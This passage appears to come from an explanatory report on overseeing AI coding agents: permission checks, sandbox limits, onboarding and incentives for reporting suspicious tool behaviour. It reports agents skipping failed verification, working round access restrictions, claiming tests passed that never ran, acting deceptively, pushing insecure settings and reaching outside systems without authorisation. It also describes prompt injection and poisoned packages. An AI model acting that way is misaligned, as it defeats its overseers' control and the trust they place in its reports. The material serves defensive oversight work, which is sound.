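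Anthropic has since improved the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to test it, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate also fell on attacks that Anthropic never saw. In a separate evaluation of prompt injection by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the check. Even without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation.

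An independent test followed in November, with much less favourable results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. It used deliberately ambiguous tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of Claude Code's check. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves the deletion.

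| Test | Unwanted actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Anthropic, tester experiment | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
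| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's tester experiment used clearly dangerous commands, whereas Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Of the 143 unwanted actions in their test, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had retrieved, so the check could hardly have enforced it.

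When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, such as only files in the development area that belong to this user and this project, the checks missed between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer harmless ones. Using a stronger model for the check didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

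The researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so each was complete and correct, whereas a busy engineer would leave things out. The study also didn't include anyone attacking the agent. Even so, the result suggests that engineers can contribute useful information that the check lacks, since they usually know whose files they meant.

### What to ask of a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in one experiment, but those commands appeared among a stream of routine prompts, with nothing to mark them as different. An engineer who receives one request a day, labelled as a change to the live database, is in a very different position,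 and none of these studies tested that situation. The case for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions is therefore still partly a judgement.

The most useful of those decisions probably comes before the work starts, when the engineer sets the scope and approves a plan. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents whose users approve individual commands from more autonomous ones whose users approve only a finished outcome, such as a proposed code change. Approving only outcomes removes most of the interruptions, but a mistake may reach shared systems before the engineer reviews it. Irreversible actions therefore need their own approval beforehand.

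Suppose an engineer asks an agent to remove old test databases. The agent could produce forty prompts, each containing a command and a long identifier. Or it could work out the whole job first and show one list of twelve databases to delete. The list would show that eleven belong to the engineer's team and are backed up, and that one belongs to the payments team, has no backup and was used this morning. An engineer has a fair chance of spotting the payments database in that list, but most would approve its identifier without a second look if it came up as prompt 31 of 40.

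No one knows how many such decisions a person can make well in a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human oversight as a limited resource, but its results come from a simulation and still need a study with real reviewers.

An organisation can roughly estimate whether its own engineers read what they approve by copying Anthropic's method. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices, and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. If engineers catch only one planted error in seven, the organisation shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard when deciding what an agent may access.

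## Explaining the reasons for controls during onboarding

People often approve permission prompts without taking them in, and knowing why the prompts exist is then little help. Loosening a sandbox's network restrictions is more deliberate, because an engineer has to find the setting and change it. They know they are weakening a control, so their view of its purpose might affect whether they go ahead. Onboarding is an employer's first chance to influence that view.

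### Rules, reasons and slogans

Engineers who know what harm a rule is meant to prevent can handle cases that its author didn't foresee. For example, a rule might let agents connect only to addresses on an approved list because, without the list, someone who hijacked an agent could make it send the project's passwords to their own server. An engineer who knows this might realise that the agent could also leak the passwords by posting them on an approved public website, even though the rule allows that connection.

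A slogan promotes an attitude without specifying what people should do. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) quote one from their own institution, "Be a Human Firewall", in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

Some explanations are phrased as reasons but give no information, such as "We restrict the network for security reasons." A 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues suggests that such explanations can work anyway. In the experiment, someone approached people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a photocopier.

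When the person had 20 pages to copy, an empty reason no longer helped, and 24% agreed, the same share as with no reason. When the person said they were in a rush, 42% agreed.

Each group had only 15 to 25 people, so the percentages are imprecise. If the pattern carries over to agent controls, though, an empty reason may persuade a new engineer to leave a default setting alone in their first week, when doing so is no trouble. It would probably do little at 11.20 on release night, when leaving the network closed could mean missing the deadline. Even a genuine reason persuaded fewer than half of the people who faced the large request. A company that asks new starters to tick a box accepting the policy learns only how they respond to a small request.

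### The argument for explaining controls

The case for giving real reasons rests on three premises:

- Engineers drop controls whose purpose they can't see.
- An explanation changes what they believe about a control.
- The belief survives a deadline.

If every claim in the list holds, a good explanation at onboarding should lead engineers to keep more controls on when work is urgent. If any one fails, engineers could enjoy the talk, pass the quiz and still open the network. The evidence is weaker for claims further down the list.

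### Do engineers drop controls that seem pointless?

Some evidence comes from static analysis tools, which scan code for likely faults. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Johnson and colleagues in which developers avoided these tools partly because they misread the warnings or couldn't tell how serious they were. But the developers also found the tools awkward to fit into their work, and an explanation wouldn't have fixed that. Similarly, the practitioner who complained to Salerno's team about having to click something every ten seconds may already have understood what the prompts were for.

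Research on compliance with security policies finds a similar mixture. In 2010 Burcu Bulgurcu and colleagues surveyed 464 employees about their employers' policies. People who knew more about security had a more positive attitude to complying, partly because they saw more benefit in it, while people who expected compliance to get in the way of their work had a more negative one. That attitude predicted whether they intended to comply. In 2019 Cram and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 95 papers, which also found that attitudes were among the stronger predictors of compliance.

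Most of this research measures intentions or self-reported behaviour. Employees may sincerely intend to follow a policy when they fill in a survey and later abandon it. The surveys also can't show that knowledge leads people to take security seriously, since people who already do probably learn more about it.

Engineers seem to drop some controls because they look pointless, but they also drop controls that they understand and find too burdensome. If a network limit blocks harmless work every day, the company should fix the limit before trying to explain it better.

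### Does an explanation change what people believe?

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested this with a deliberately dull task: students watched a screen and pressed a key whenever a dot of light appeared. The researchers varied whether students heard a reason for the task (that it could help their concentration), whether the experimenter admitted that it was boring, and whether the instructions stressed choice or obligation. They then left the students alone and timed how long they carried on.

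Students who received at least two of these forms of support carried on for longer than those who received one or none. Their behaviour also matched their feelings better, as those who carried on tended to be the ones who said they valued the task. This suggests that giving a reason works best alongside other support. An employer that explains the network limit should also admit that it will sometimes be a nuisance, and give engineers some say in how they work within it.

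Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017), in *The effect of rationale on motivation and performance outcomes*, pooled experiments of this type and found that giving people a rationale for a task generally led them to value it more and do it better. An explanation can therefore change beliefs, at least for a while. But a student pressing a key in response to dots of light gives up only a few dull minutes, with nobody waiting for them to finish.

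An explanation can also create a false belief. In a 15-month trial at a large company, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), employees who clicked on a fake phishing email saw a training page. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. An engineer who hears only what a sandbox prevents could similarly conclude that an agent inside it can't do harm.

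### Does the belief survive a deadline?

Phishing trials are the closest thing to a test. An employer sends staff fake versions of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and usually shows training to anyone who clicks. These trials avoid the weaknesses of surveys because they record what people do during ordinary work, often months after the explanation. However, they don't compare busy days with quiet ones.

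Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of a San Diego hospital system over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of four types of training. After clicking on a fake email, people in the training groups saw a lesson and people in the control group saw an error page. On average, the trained groups had a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made far more difference. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%.

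Everyone at the hospital also had to take an annual security course, which is more like an onboarding talk. Employees who had just finished it failed about as often as those who had finished it many months before. The estimated odds of failing fell by only 0.2% for each additional 30 days since the course, whereas we would expect them to rise if the course had helped and its effect then faded.

This part of the study was not a randomised comparison and had no group that had never taken a course, so a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same flat line as a course with no benefit. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, because earlier research that Ho and colleagues cite found that people's gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months. They also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which more training time was associated with fewer incidents, but organisations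 that invest in training probably invest in other protections too.

Part of the explanation is that few people took in the lesson. Over half of the sessions on the hospital's training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of sessions. People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later, perhaps because the lesson worked or because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because people who completed a static page showed no such improvement. This isn't decisive, because finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, which may have filtered out more of the careless people.

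Training did worse in the 2021 trial. Among more than 14,000 employees, the half who saw a voluntary training page after a mistake went on to click 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the half who didn't. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times, compared with 2,155).

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), three of the same researchers and two others tested which part of phishing training helps. They sent 4,554 employees three fake phishing emails over six weeks and interviewed 25 of the employees. This time training helped a little, but a message that warned of consequences and taught nothing worked just as well. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder and that people fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention. Even the employees who fell for it most often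 said the training had told them nothing new. Many hadn't read it, partly because they lacked time.

### What the trials mean for an onboarding talk

Phishing is an imperfect comparison for agent controls, because a phishing email works when the victim doesn't notice the danger, whereas an engineer who opens the network knows what they are changing. Knowledge might matter more when the choice is deliberate. According to the paper on the 2021 trial, it is also unclear whether the results apply to software companies.

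But engineers who use AI may have a similar problem. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them complete a coding task with an AI agent. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent (one passage in the paper gives the number who didn't as 12), even though some had described the relevant risks minutes earlier. Only two later caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. The sample is small, and some participants may have cared less because the code wasn't for their job. In the North Carolina State survey, people who knew about agent incidents also tended to be less careful about approvals, though that doesn't show that the knowledge was the cause.

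A one-off talk will therefore probably teach engineers something, but by itself it is unlikely to change their behaviour much on a release night six months later. It may still be worth an hour, because engineers need to be told the reasons for controls before they can remember them, though a company shouldn't count attendance as evidence that engineers will leave the controls on.

Reminders at the moment of decision look more promising. In the 2021 trial, employees clicked 3,964 times when the fake emails had no warning and 1,427 times when they had a short one, a fall of 64%. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion brought the total to 1,289, which wasn't significantly better than the short one. The effect may be smaller in real use, because the company put warnings only on fake emails and staff could have learned to treat them as a sign of a test. Bappy and colleagues cite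 an experiment more relevant to coding agents, by Serafini and colleagues, in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure AI-generated code.

For the blocked download, this suggests a short message that names the blocked address and the person to call, with the full explanation behind a link. Reasons still matter for things the phishing trials didn't measure, such as recognising a danger the rule doesn't cover, or noticing that a control is no longer needed and asking an administrator to change it.

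### Developers who set their own limits

Some engineers adopt controls without waiting for an explanation. Several of the developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed had set their own limits on their agents without any guidance from their employers. One had stopped his agent from writing files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. Another began the coding task by writing a configuration file for the agent's behaviour. A third insisted on reviewing every proposed change separately, and was alarmed to discover during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer.

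These developers accepted inconvenience to keep limits they had set themselves. That supports the idea that people keep controls whose purpose they can see, although 15 interviews can't show how common this is. The developer who removed write access did so after seeing an agent change the wrong files, which probably makes a stronger impression than reading about the risk on a training slide.

However, limits based on personal experience have gaps. Removing write access protects against unwanted edits, but an agent that can read a password and use the network can still leak it. An engineer who has never seen a leak may not think of that. The researchers describe the developers' home-made strategies as effective when applied, but they didn't test whether the permission limits prevented any harm.

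An employer could ask new engineers early on which limits they already use and why. Some of those limits would be worth applying to everyone, and the answers would show which risks the engineers haven't considered.

### Explaining the network limit

For the team in the release-night example, a written explanation might read as follows. The company, its response times and its staff are invented.

> Your agent can connect only to addresses on the approved list. Hidden instructions in a web page or bug report can hijack an agent, which could then try to send our passwords to a stranger's server. The list blocks that connection, and it blocks downloads from sources that nobody here has checked, where an attacker may have published a fake package. The list doesn't make the agent safe, because the agent can still delete files or leak data through an approved site that accepts uploads, and a harmful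 package can turn up in an approved source. The limit will sometimes block work that you need to do. When that happens, leave it on and don't ask the agent to find another way. The error looks the same whether the request is harmless or not, so check that the package exists and that the project needs it. Then call the security engineer on duty, who can approve the address in about 20 minutes during the day and up to an hour at night. If you can't reach anyone, call the release manager, who can move the deadline. An agent doesn't need this limit if it has no passwords or private data and nothing it produces will reach our systems or customers. If you think that describes your work, ask us to remove it. We will review the limit in March, when our own store of checked packages opens.

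The paragraph about what the limit misses is meant to prevent the false sense of safety seen in the 2021 phishing trial. Stating the delay honestly is like admitting that the dots of light are boring, and it also gives the team a number to plan around. If approval can take an hour at night, the team should test its downloads well before 11.20.

Companies are most likely to leave out the last paragraph, since it invites argument. But a reason that could never lapse is hard to tell apart from a slogan. An engineer who knows when the reason lapses can see that it still holds on release night, when the agent is working on code that will go to a customer, and can make a proper case for lifting the control on a day when it doesn't.

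All of this depends on the company doing what it told engineers it would do. In the original example, the colleague who looked after the list had gone home. If an engineer follows the explanation once and nobody answers the phone, they will probably remember that longer than anything it said.

### A first-week exercise

An engineer could learn the same points by using the control in an exercise. The exercise needs to run on a disposable copy of a project, with made-up passwords and no connection to any real system.

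In the first part, the agent reads a bug report that contains a hidden instruction and sends the made-up passwords to a test server the company owns. The engineer then switches on the network limit, repeats the task and sees the connection fail. In the second part, the limit blocks a package that the project needs. The engineer has 15 minutes to check the package, call the person who approves addresses and finish the task. The call should go to the real number, because that also tests whether someone answers.

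The company should use a scripted attack for the onboarding demonstration and tell engineers that it is scripted. Current models resist most injected instructions, so a live demonstration would usually fail, and new engineers might reasonably conclude that they don't need the limit.

The hospital trial gives only weak support for interactive lessons, and it involved a different threat. An employer that hires enough people could test the exercise by randomly choosing half of its new starters to do it in their first week and the other half to do it after three months. Just before the second group's turn, the employer could compare how many people in each group had opened the network and how many had asked for an address through the proper route. The test would work only where engineers are free to change the setting.

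### When the tools change

An explanation can become outdated even if engineers remember it well. For example, an engineer who learned how Claude Code worked before its automated check became the default would still expect prompts that no longer appear.

An annual course could come eleven months after a relevant change, so it makes more sense to update engineers when the change happens, for example when a connector gains access to new data or the company alters what its sandbox blocks. The update could be a single five-minute scenario. Each explanation also needs a named owner who checks it against the current settings, because the engineers who read it usually can't tell when it's out of date.

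Ho and colleagues cite research linking frequent warnings and phishing tests to stress and fatigue. A company that announces every minor update may therefore train people to ignore the important ones.

### Contractors and people who aren't engineers

A contractor who joins for three weeks can do as much damage with an agent as a permanent employee. But the contractor may miss the monthly onboarding session and use a laptop that the company's managed policy doesn't cover. The simplest arrangement is to make the onboarding exercise a condition of receiving credentials and to give contractors the same night-time contact as everyone else. If the contractor's own employer has different rules, somebody should decide before work starts which rules apply.

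Employees outside engineering now build software with AI too. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss et al., 2026) describes a video tool that a marketing employee at the consultancy Thoughtworks built with several AI products. When the company's AI engineers tried to expand it, the AI recommended making a file store public, claiming that every company does it. It offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. In a second near miss, an automated account received permission to create access tokens that would have given far more access than the task required. The team noticed this before running the code.

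The people who caught these problems were engineers who knew what to ask. A marketing employee may not know what a token is, so an explanation for them should start from consequences they recognise, such as a competitor seeing an unreleased campaign. It could teach them one habit, to stop and ask someone whenever an AI tool suggests making something public or granting wider access. Koul and colleagues recommend this habit, but they also want templates with private storage and safe password handling already set up, and automatic checks that stop unsafe code from going live. That seems right, because people with less background knowledge are less likely to spot a bad suggestion and depend more on the defaults.

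### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. One stated reason for the change is the burden on smaller companies. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

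The duty covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. It therefore covers a bank whose engineers use a coding agent, which the safety chapter of the code of practice for model developers does not. The duty also extends to other people who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf, which would normally include contractors. Employers have to take account of people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and of the context in which they will use the system. Giving a marketing assistant and a database engineer the same slides would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

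The consolidated text of the Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). It doesn't mention sandboxes, permission prompts or any other agent control. The European Commission advised in 2025 that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough in many cases, but it was interpreting the older, stricter duty. Its guidance didn't prescribe a curriculum, test or certificate (interface, *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*). The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply.

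The first-week exercise would probably count towards the duty, but a general course on AI risks might satisfy it too. An employer could comply with Article 4 and still have engineers who don't know why their agent can't reach a server or whom to call about it.

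## Reporting suspicious tool behaviour and rewarding false-positive reports

Engineers are often the first people to see an agent or a tool behave oddly, and sometimes the only ones. A log may record the same event, but someone has to know which log to check. An organisation that wants early warning therefore has to tell engineers what to look for and reward them for reporting it, even when it will probably turn out to be harmless. The cases below mostly involve AI agents and the software they depend on, but the best figures on whether staff will report concern phishing emails.

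### Signs an engineer can see

Suspicious tool behaviour is anything an agent or one of its tools visibly does that the task doesn't explain. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, which an engineer usually can't see, or on harm, because waiting for harm defeats the purpose of reporting early.

| Sign | Example | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A network call nobody asked for | An agent correcting a spelling mistake contacts an unfamiliar server | A tool is checking for updates |
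| A search for credentials | After a login error, the agent looks for other keys | The project keeps ordinary settings in the same files |
| A retry that skips a failed check | A release fails a test and the agent tries again without it | The test was already broken |
| A changed tool description | A calendar connector now requests access to files | The supplier has added attachments |
| A claim of work not done | The agent reports that all tests passed, but the log shows that none ran | The agent misread an old result |

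The harmless explanation in each row is usually the right one, so an engineer who reports only what looks like an attack will report almost nothing.

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent retried a failed release with the verification step turned off. In another, an agent wanted help debugging a script and prepared to post it on an outside code-sharing service, although the script might have been confidential. In a third, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. None of the five signs quite covers an agent that makes a plausible guess and picks the wrong target, so a reporting form needs a "something else" option.

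An agent's behaviour is worth checking when it has just hit an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-reading tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", where the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. An engineer who sees an agent succeed straight after an access error could ask how it got in.

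The agent's own account of its work may not help. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25, the agent both overreached and acted deceptively, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

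That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the catalogue would probably have missed any agent that erased the evidence. The totals are also a poor guide to how common each behaviour is. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's published assessments of its models, and a developer that discloses more will appear more often.

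### Half a second in XZ

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was running speed tests when he noticed that remote logins to his machine took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and used a surprising amount of processor time. He also remembered odd error messages from an automated test a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression library used across Linux systems, and found a backdoor that would have let whoever held the matching key run commands on affected servers.

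A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the XZ Utils maintainer before adding a backdoor to the project. Andres Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the altered versions had reached mainly test releases and other fast-updating versions of Linux, and distributors withdrew them.

A slow login rarely means a backdoor, and nobody would have blamed Freund for ignoring one. He investigated in stages, checking first which program was slow and then which part of it, and each answer made the next hour of work easier to justify. An organisation can handle reports the same way, using a quick first check to decide whether a longer investigation is worthwhile.

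A similar accident exposed a hostile package inside an agent tool in March 2026. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, noticed that his computer had slowed almost to a stop. A connector in his AI coding editor had automatically installed a new version of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models, and an attacker had added code to that version to steal passwords and keys. A mistake in the malicious code made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. McMahon investigated and reported it, and the public package index blocked the release the same day.

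Both attackers carelessly left something for a user to notice, but others don't. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported a fake connector for the email service Postmark that had worked normally through fifteen versions. The sixteenth secretly copied an outside address on every email an agent sent. An engineer watching the agent would have seen emails going out as usual, but Koi's scanning software detected the change. Staff reports can therefore supplement, but not replace, the comparison of tool versions that OWASP recommends.

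### When a report is worth checking

Suppose a sign has probability p of being a real problem. Checking it costs c, and catching a real problem avoids a loss of L. The expected saving from a check is p × L, so the organisation gains whenever p × L is greater than c, which means:

p > c/L

If a check costs $50 and catching a real problem prevents a $200,000 loss, an organisation could check 3,999 harmless reports for every real one and still break even (50/200,000, or 1 in 4,000).

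The calculation assumes that checks catch every real problem early enough to prevent the whole loss. If they catch only half of the real problems, the threshold doubles to 1 in 2,000. If the loss would be only $5,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 100. An organisation will rarely know the catch rate or the size of the loss well, but the threshold stays low over a wide range of guesses because serious losses are much larger than the cost of a quick check.

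### Why the engineer keeps quiet

The engineer faces different costs. Let k be the personal cost of a false alarm, which includes the time it takes to report, the interrupted work and the embarrassment. Let b be the personal credit for reporting a real problem. A report gives an expected benefit of p × b and an expected cost of (1 − p) × k. If the engineer cares only about these, they will report when:

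p > k/(b + k)

If a false alarm is as unpleasant as a correct report is pleasant, an engineer will report suspicious tool behaviour only when it is more likely than not to be a real problem. Even if the credit for a correct report is worth three times the embarrassment of a false alarm, the engineer will still stay silent when the chance of a real problem is below 1 in 4.

Suppose a connector requests access to files it has never needed, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it is hostile. Checking it costs $50 and is worth $2,000 to the organisation on average, but both of these engineers would not report it.

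Larger prizes for real catches won't close the gap, because the credit (b) would have to be worth 3,999 times the burden of a false alarm (k) to bring the engineer's threshold down to 1 in 4,000. Reducing that burden works much better. If engineers can report with one click and are thanked whatever the outcome, k might fall to a hundredth of b, which would lower the threshold to about 1 in 100.

An organisation benefits from hearing about suspicious signs even though nearly all of them will be harmless. It therefore has to reward people for good-faith reports that turn out to be false positives, at least enough to make up for the trouble of reporting.

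The reward for a false-positive report should do little more than offset the time and trouble of filing it. If a false alarm leaves engineers better off than silence does, they gain from filing any report, even one about nothing. A sincere thank-you and a few minutes of credited time are about right, while a $100 voucher per report would encourage baseless ones.

Real engineers aren't so calculating. Many would report out of duty or curiosity, as Freund did with no prospect of a bonus. Others would report because they'd expect trouble if a problem they had ignored came to light later. The model is most useful for describing people who are busy and unsure, and who will ignore a possible warning sign if reporting it is a nuisance.

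### Thirty people who see the same thing

An organisation doesn't need everyone to report suspicious tool behaviour. Suppose a connector's description changes and 30 engineers see the new one, each with a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one engineer does is about 96%.

That figure assumes that one engineer's silence doesn't make another's more likely. In practice, it probably does. Suppose that on half of all days everyone is rushing towards a release and nobody reports anything, while on the other half each person has a 20% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 10%, but the chance that at least one person reports is now only about 50%.

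Engineers may also assume that a colleague has already sent a report. If that cuts each person's chance of reporting from 10% to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 45%. Saying on the reporting page that duplicates are welcome would help, and duplicates add little work because one check is enough to resolve them all.

The calculation is not reassuring when only one person can see the behaviour. If an agent searches for credentials on a single laptop, the chance of a report is just the chance that the engineer using it will report it. Staff reports are therefore much more likely to catch changes to shared tools than to catch an agent's behaviour in one session.

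### What happened when staff had a button

The best test of these ideas comes from email. In their 15-month phishing trial, Lain and colleagues studied a button that let about 21,000 employees report suspicious messages. Employees who used computers often and for varied work reported 22% of the fake phishing emails, compared with 10% for those who rarely used a computer and about 8% for those who mainly used a single specialised program. The 10% rate in the example of the 30 engineers is therefore realistic for email, and cautious for people with good computer skills.

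About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, the company would get between 8 and 25 reports, and that at least one would probably arrive in the first five minutes. That holds for 25 reports, where the chance is 93%, but with 8 it is only 57%, assuming the reports are independent. In both cases the company would very probably get a report within half an hour, soon enough to warn most of the other employees.

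The daily share of fake emails that people reported also didn't fall over the 15 months, and Lain and colleagues found no significant "reporting fatigue". The reporting load was light for most people, though, since 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer.

The trial offers some support for thanking people who report. Some employees heard back about every report, while others heard back only when they had reported a legitimate email. Among people who reported at least once, those who received positive feedback went on to report more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because the researchers counted anyone who had reported only legitimate emails as having had no positive feedback, even if the company would have thanked them for reporting a phishing email. People who send more reports are more likely to catch a real phishing email, so frequent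 reporters would have tended to end up in the positive-feedback group even if the feedback had no effect.

The trial didn't test thanks for false alarms at all. That part of the argument still rests on the two thresholds.

Suspicious emails are also easier to report than suspicious agent behaviour. Reporting an email takes a few seconds, whereas an engineer who stops an agent halfway through a job may lose an hour. Suspicious emails resemble each other and most staff have seen dozens, but an engineer may see only one odd connector in a year and not recognise it. So reporting rates for agents could well be lower, though nobody has yet published a comparable trial.

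### A missing tool on an aircraft carrier

In a 1995 article, Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a sailor on the US Navy aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who lost a tool on deck and reported it. Because a jet engine can suck in a loose tool, the ship sent every aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

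The search cost far more than $50, but the loss at stake was an aircraft and its crew, so even a small risk justified it. The ceremony probably mattered more to the rest of the crew than to the sailor. Unlike a private email of thanks, it showed thousands of people how someone who stops flight operations over a missing tool is treated, so they had less reason to fear doing the same.

The story is limited evidence because it describes a single event, which people retell because it is flattering, and nobody compared the Carl Vinson with ships that punished such reports. The sailor was also admitting his own mistake, which takes more courage than reporting a suspicious connector and depends on protection from blame. Still, a company can copy the public recognition with little effort, for example by describing a well-made false-positive report at a monthly engineering meeting, with the reporter's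 permission.

### Too many reports

An obvious objection to rewarding false alarms is that a company will get too many of them. Suppose 500 engineers each send one report a month. At $50 a check, those 6,000 reports a year cost $300,000, so they break even only if they prevent an average of 1.5 losses of $200,000 a year. Many companies would expect fewer. Each report needs only a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing such a loss to justify its check, but the total cost can still exceed the savings if most reports are about nothing.

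Automatic sorting reduces the time people spend reviewing reports. Employees in the phishing trial reported 7,191 emails, not counting the researchers' fakes, and 82% of these were harmless or spam. Software made most of the decisions, leaving 689 for people, or about 1.5 a day. People overturned the software's verdict in only 50. But the company already had a mature email filter. No equivalent exists for strange agent behaviour, so a company would have to start with simpler steps, such as grouping reports about the same connector and checking a tool's version against a list of known updates.

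A second risk is that engineers will game the rewards. If a manager sets a target of two reports a month, engineers will send two, and the easiest ones to write will be the least useful. Rewarding only the reports that turn out to be real brings back the penalty for being wrong. Giving credit for speed and detail avoids both problems, because engineers control how soon they report and whether they say what the agent was supposed to be doing, but not whether the connector is hostile.

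Reviewers also get tired, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare example from an AI company. The company's automated monitors flag faults in training environments, the artificial tasks on which its models practise. One such fault is that a model can complete the task by cheating. A person had to judge each flag, and by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

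Software raised these flags, not staff, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many it wrongly dismissed. Engineers' reports could easily be dismissed in the same way, perhaps with worse effects. An engineer who was right but received a form reply will probably not report again, whereas a monitor will keep raising the same flag. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise.

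Another remedy is to check the dismissals. If a team dismisses 400 reports a month, a second reviewer could re-examine 20 chosen at random. Two mistakes among the 20 would suggest 40 among the 400, which is a rough estimate but enough for the company to know it has a problem.

### Couldn't software watch instead?

Monitoring software can search on a scale that people can't, but someone has to point it at the right records. A company that spends its money on monitoring therefore still has reason to ask engineers to report suspicious tool behaviour, even though METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident in its catalogue.

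In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

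Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that the wider search worked. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for around seven months, and people noticed it because they were handling the records for another reason. A company with fewer resources will have larger gaps in its monitoring and a greater need for engineers who mention what they see.

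### A reporting system that engineers might use

The best place for the report button is inside the coding agent's window, because engineers who have to find a form on the company intranet will often put off reporting. One click should stop the agent and send the session record to the security team. The engineer adds a sentence about what seemed odd and can leave any other fields blank.

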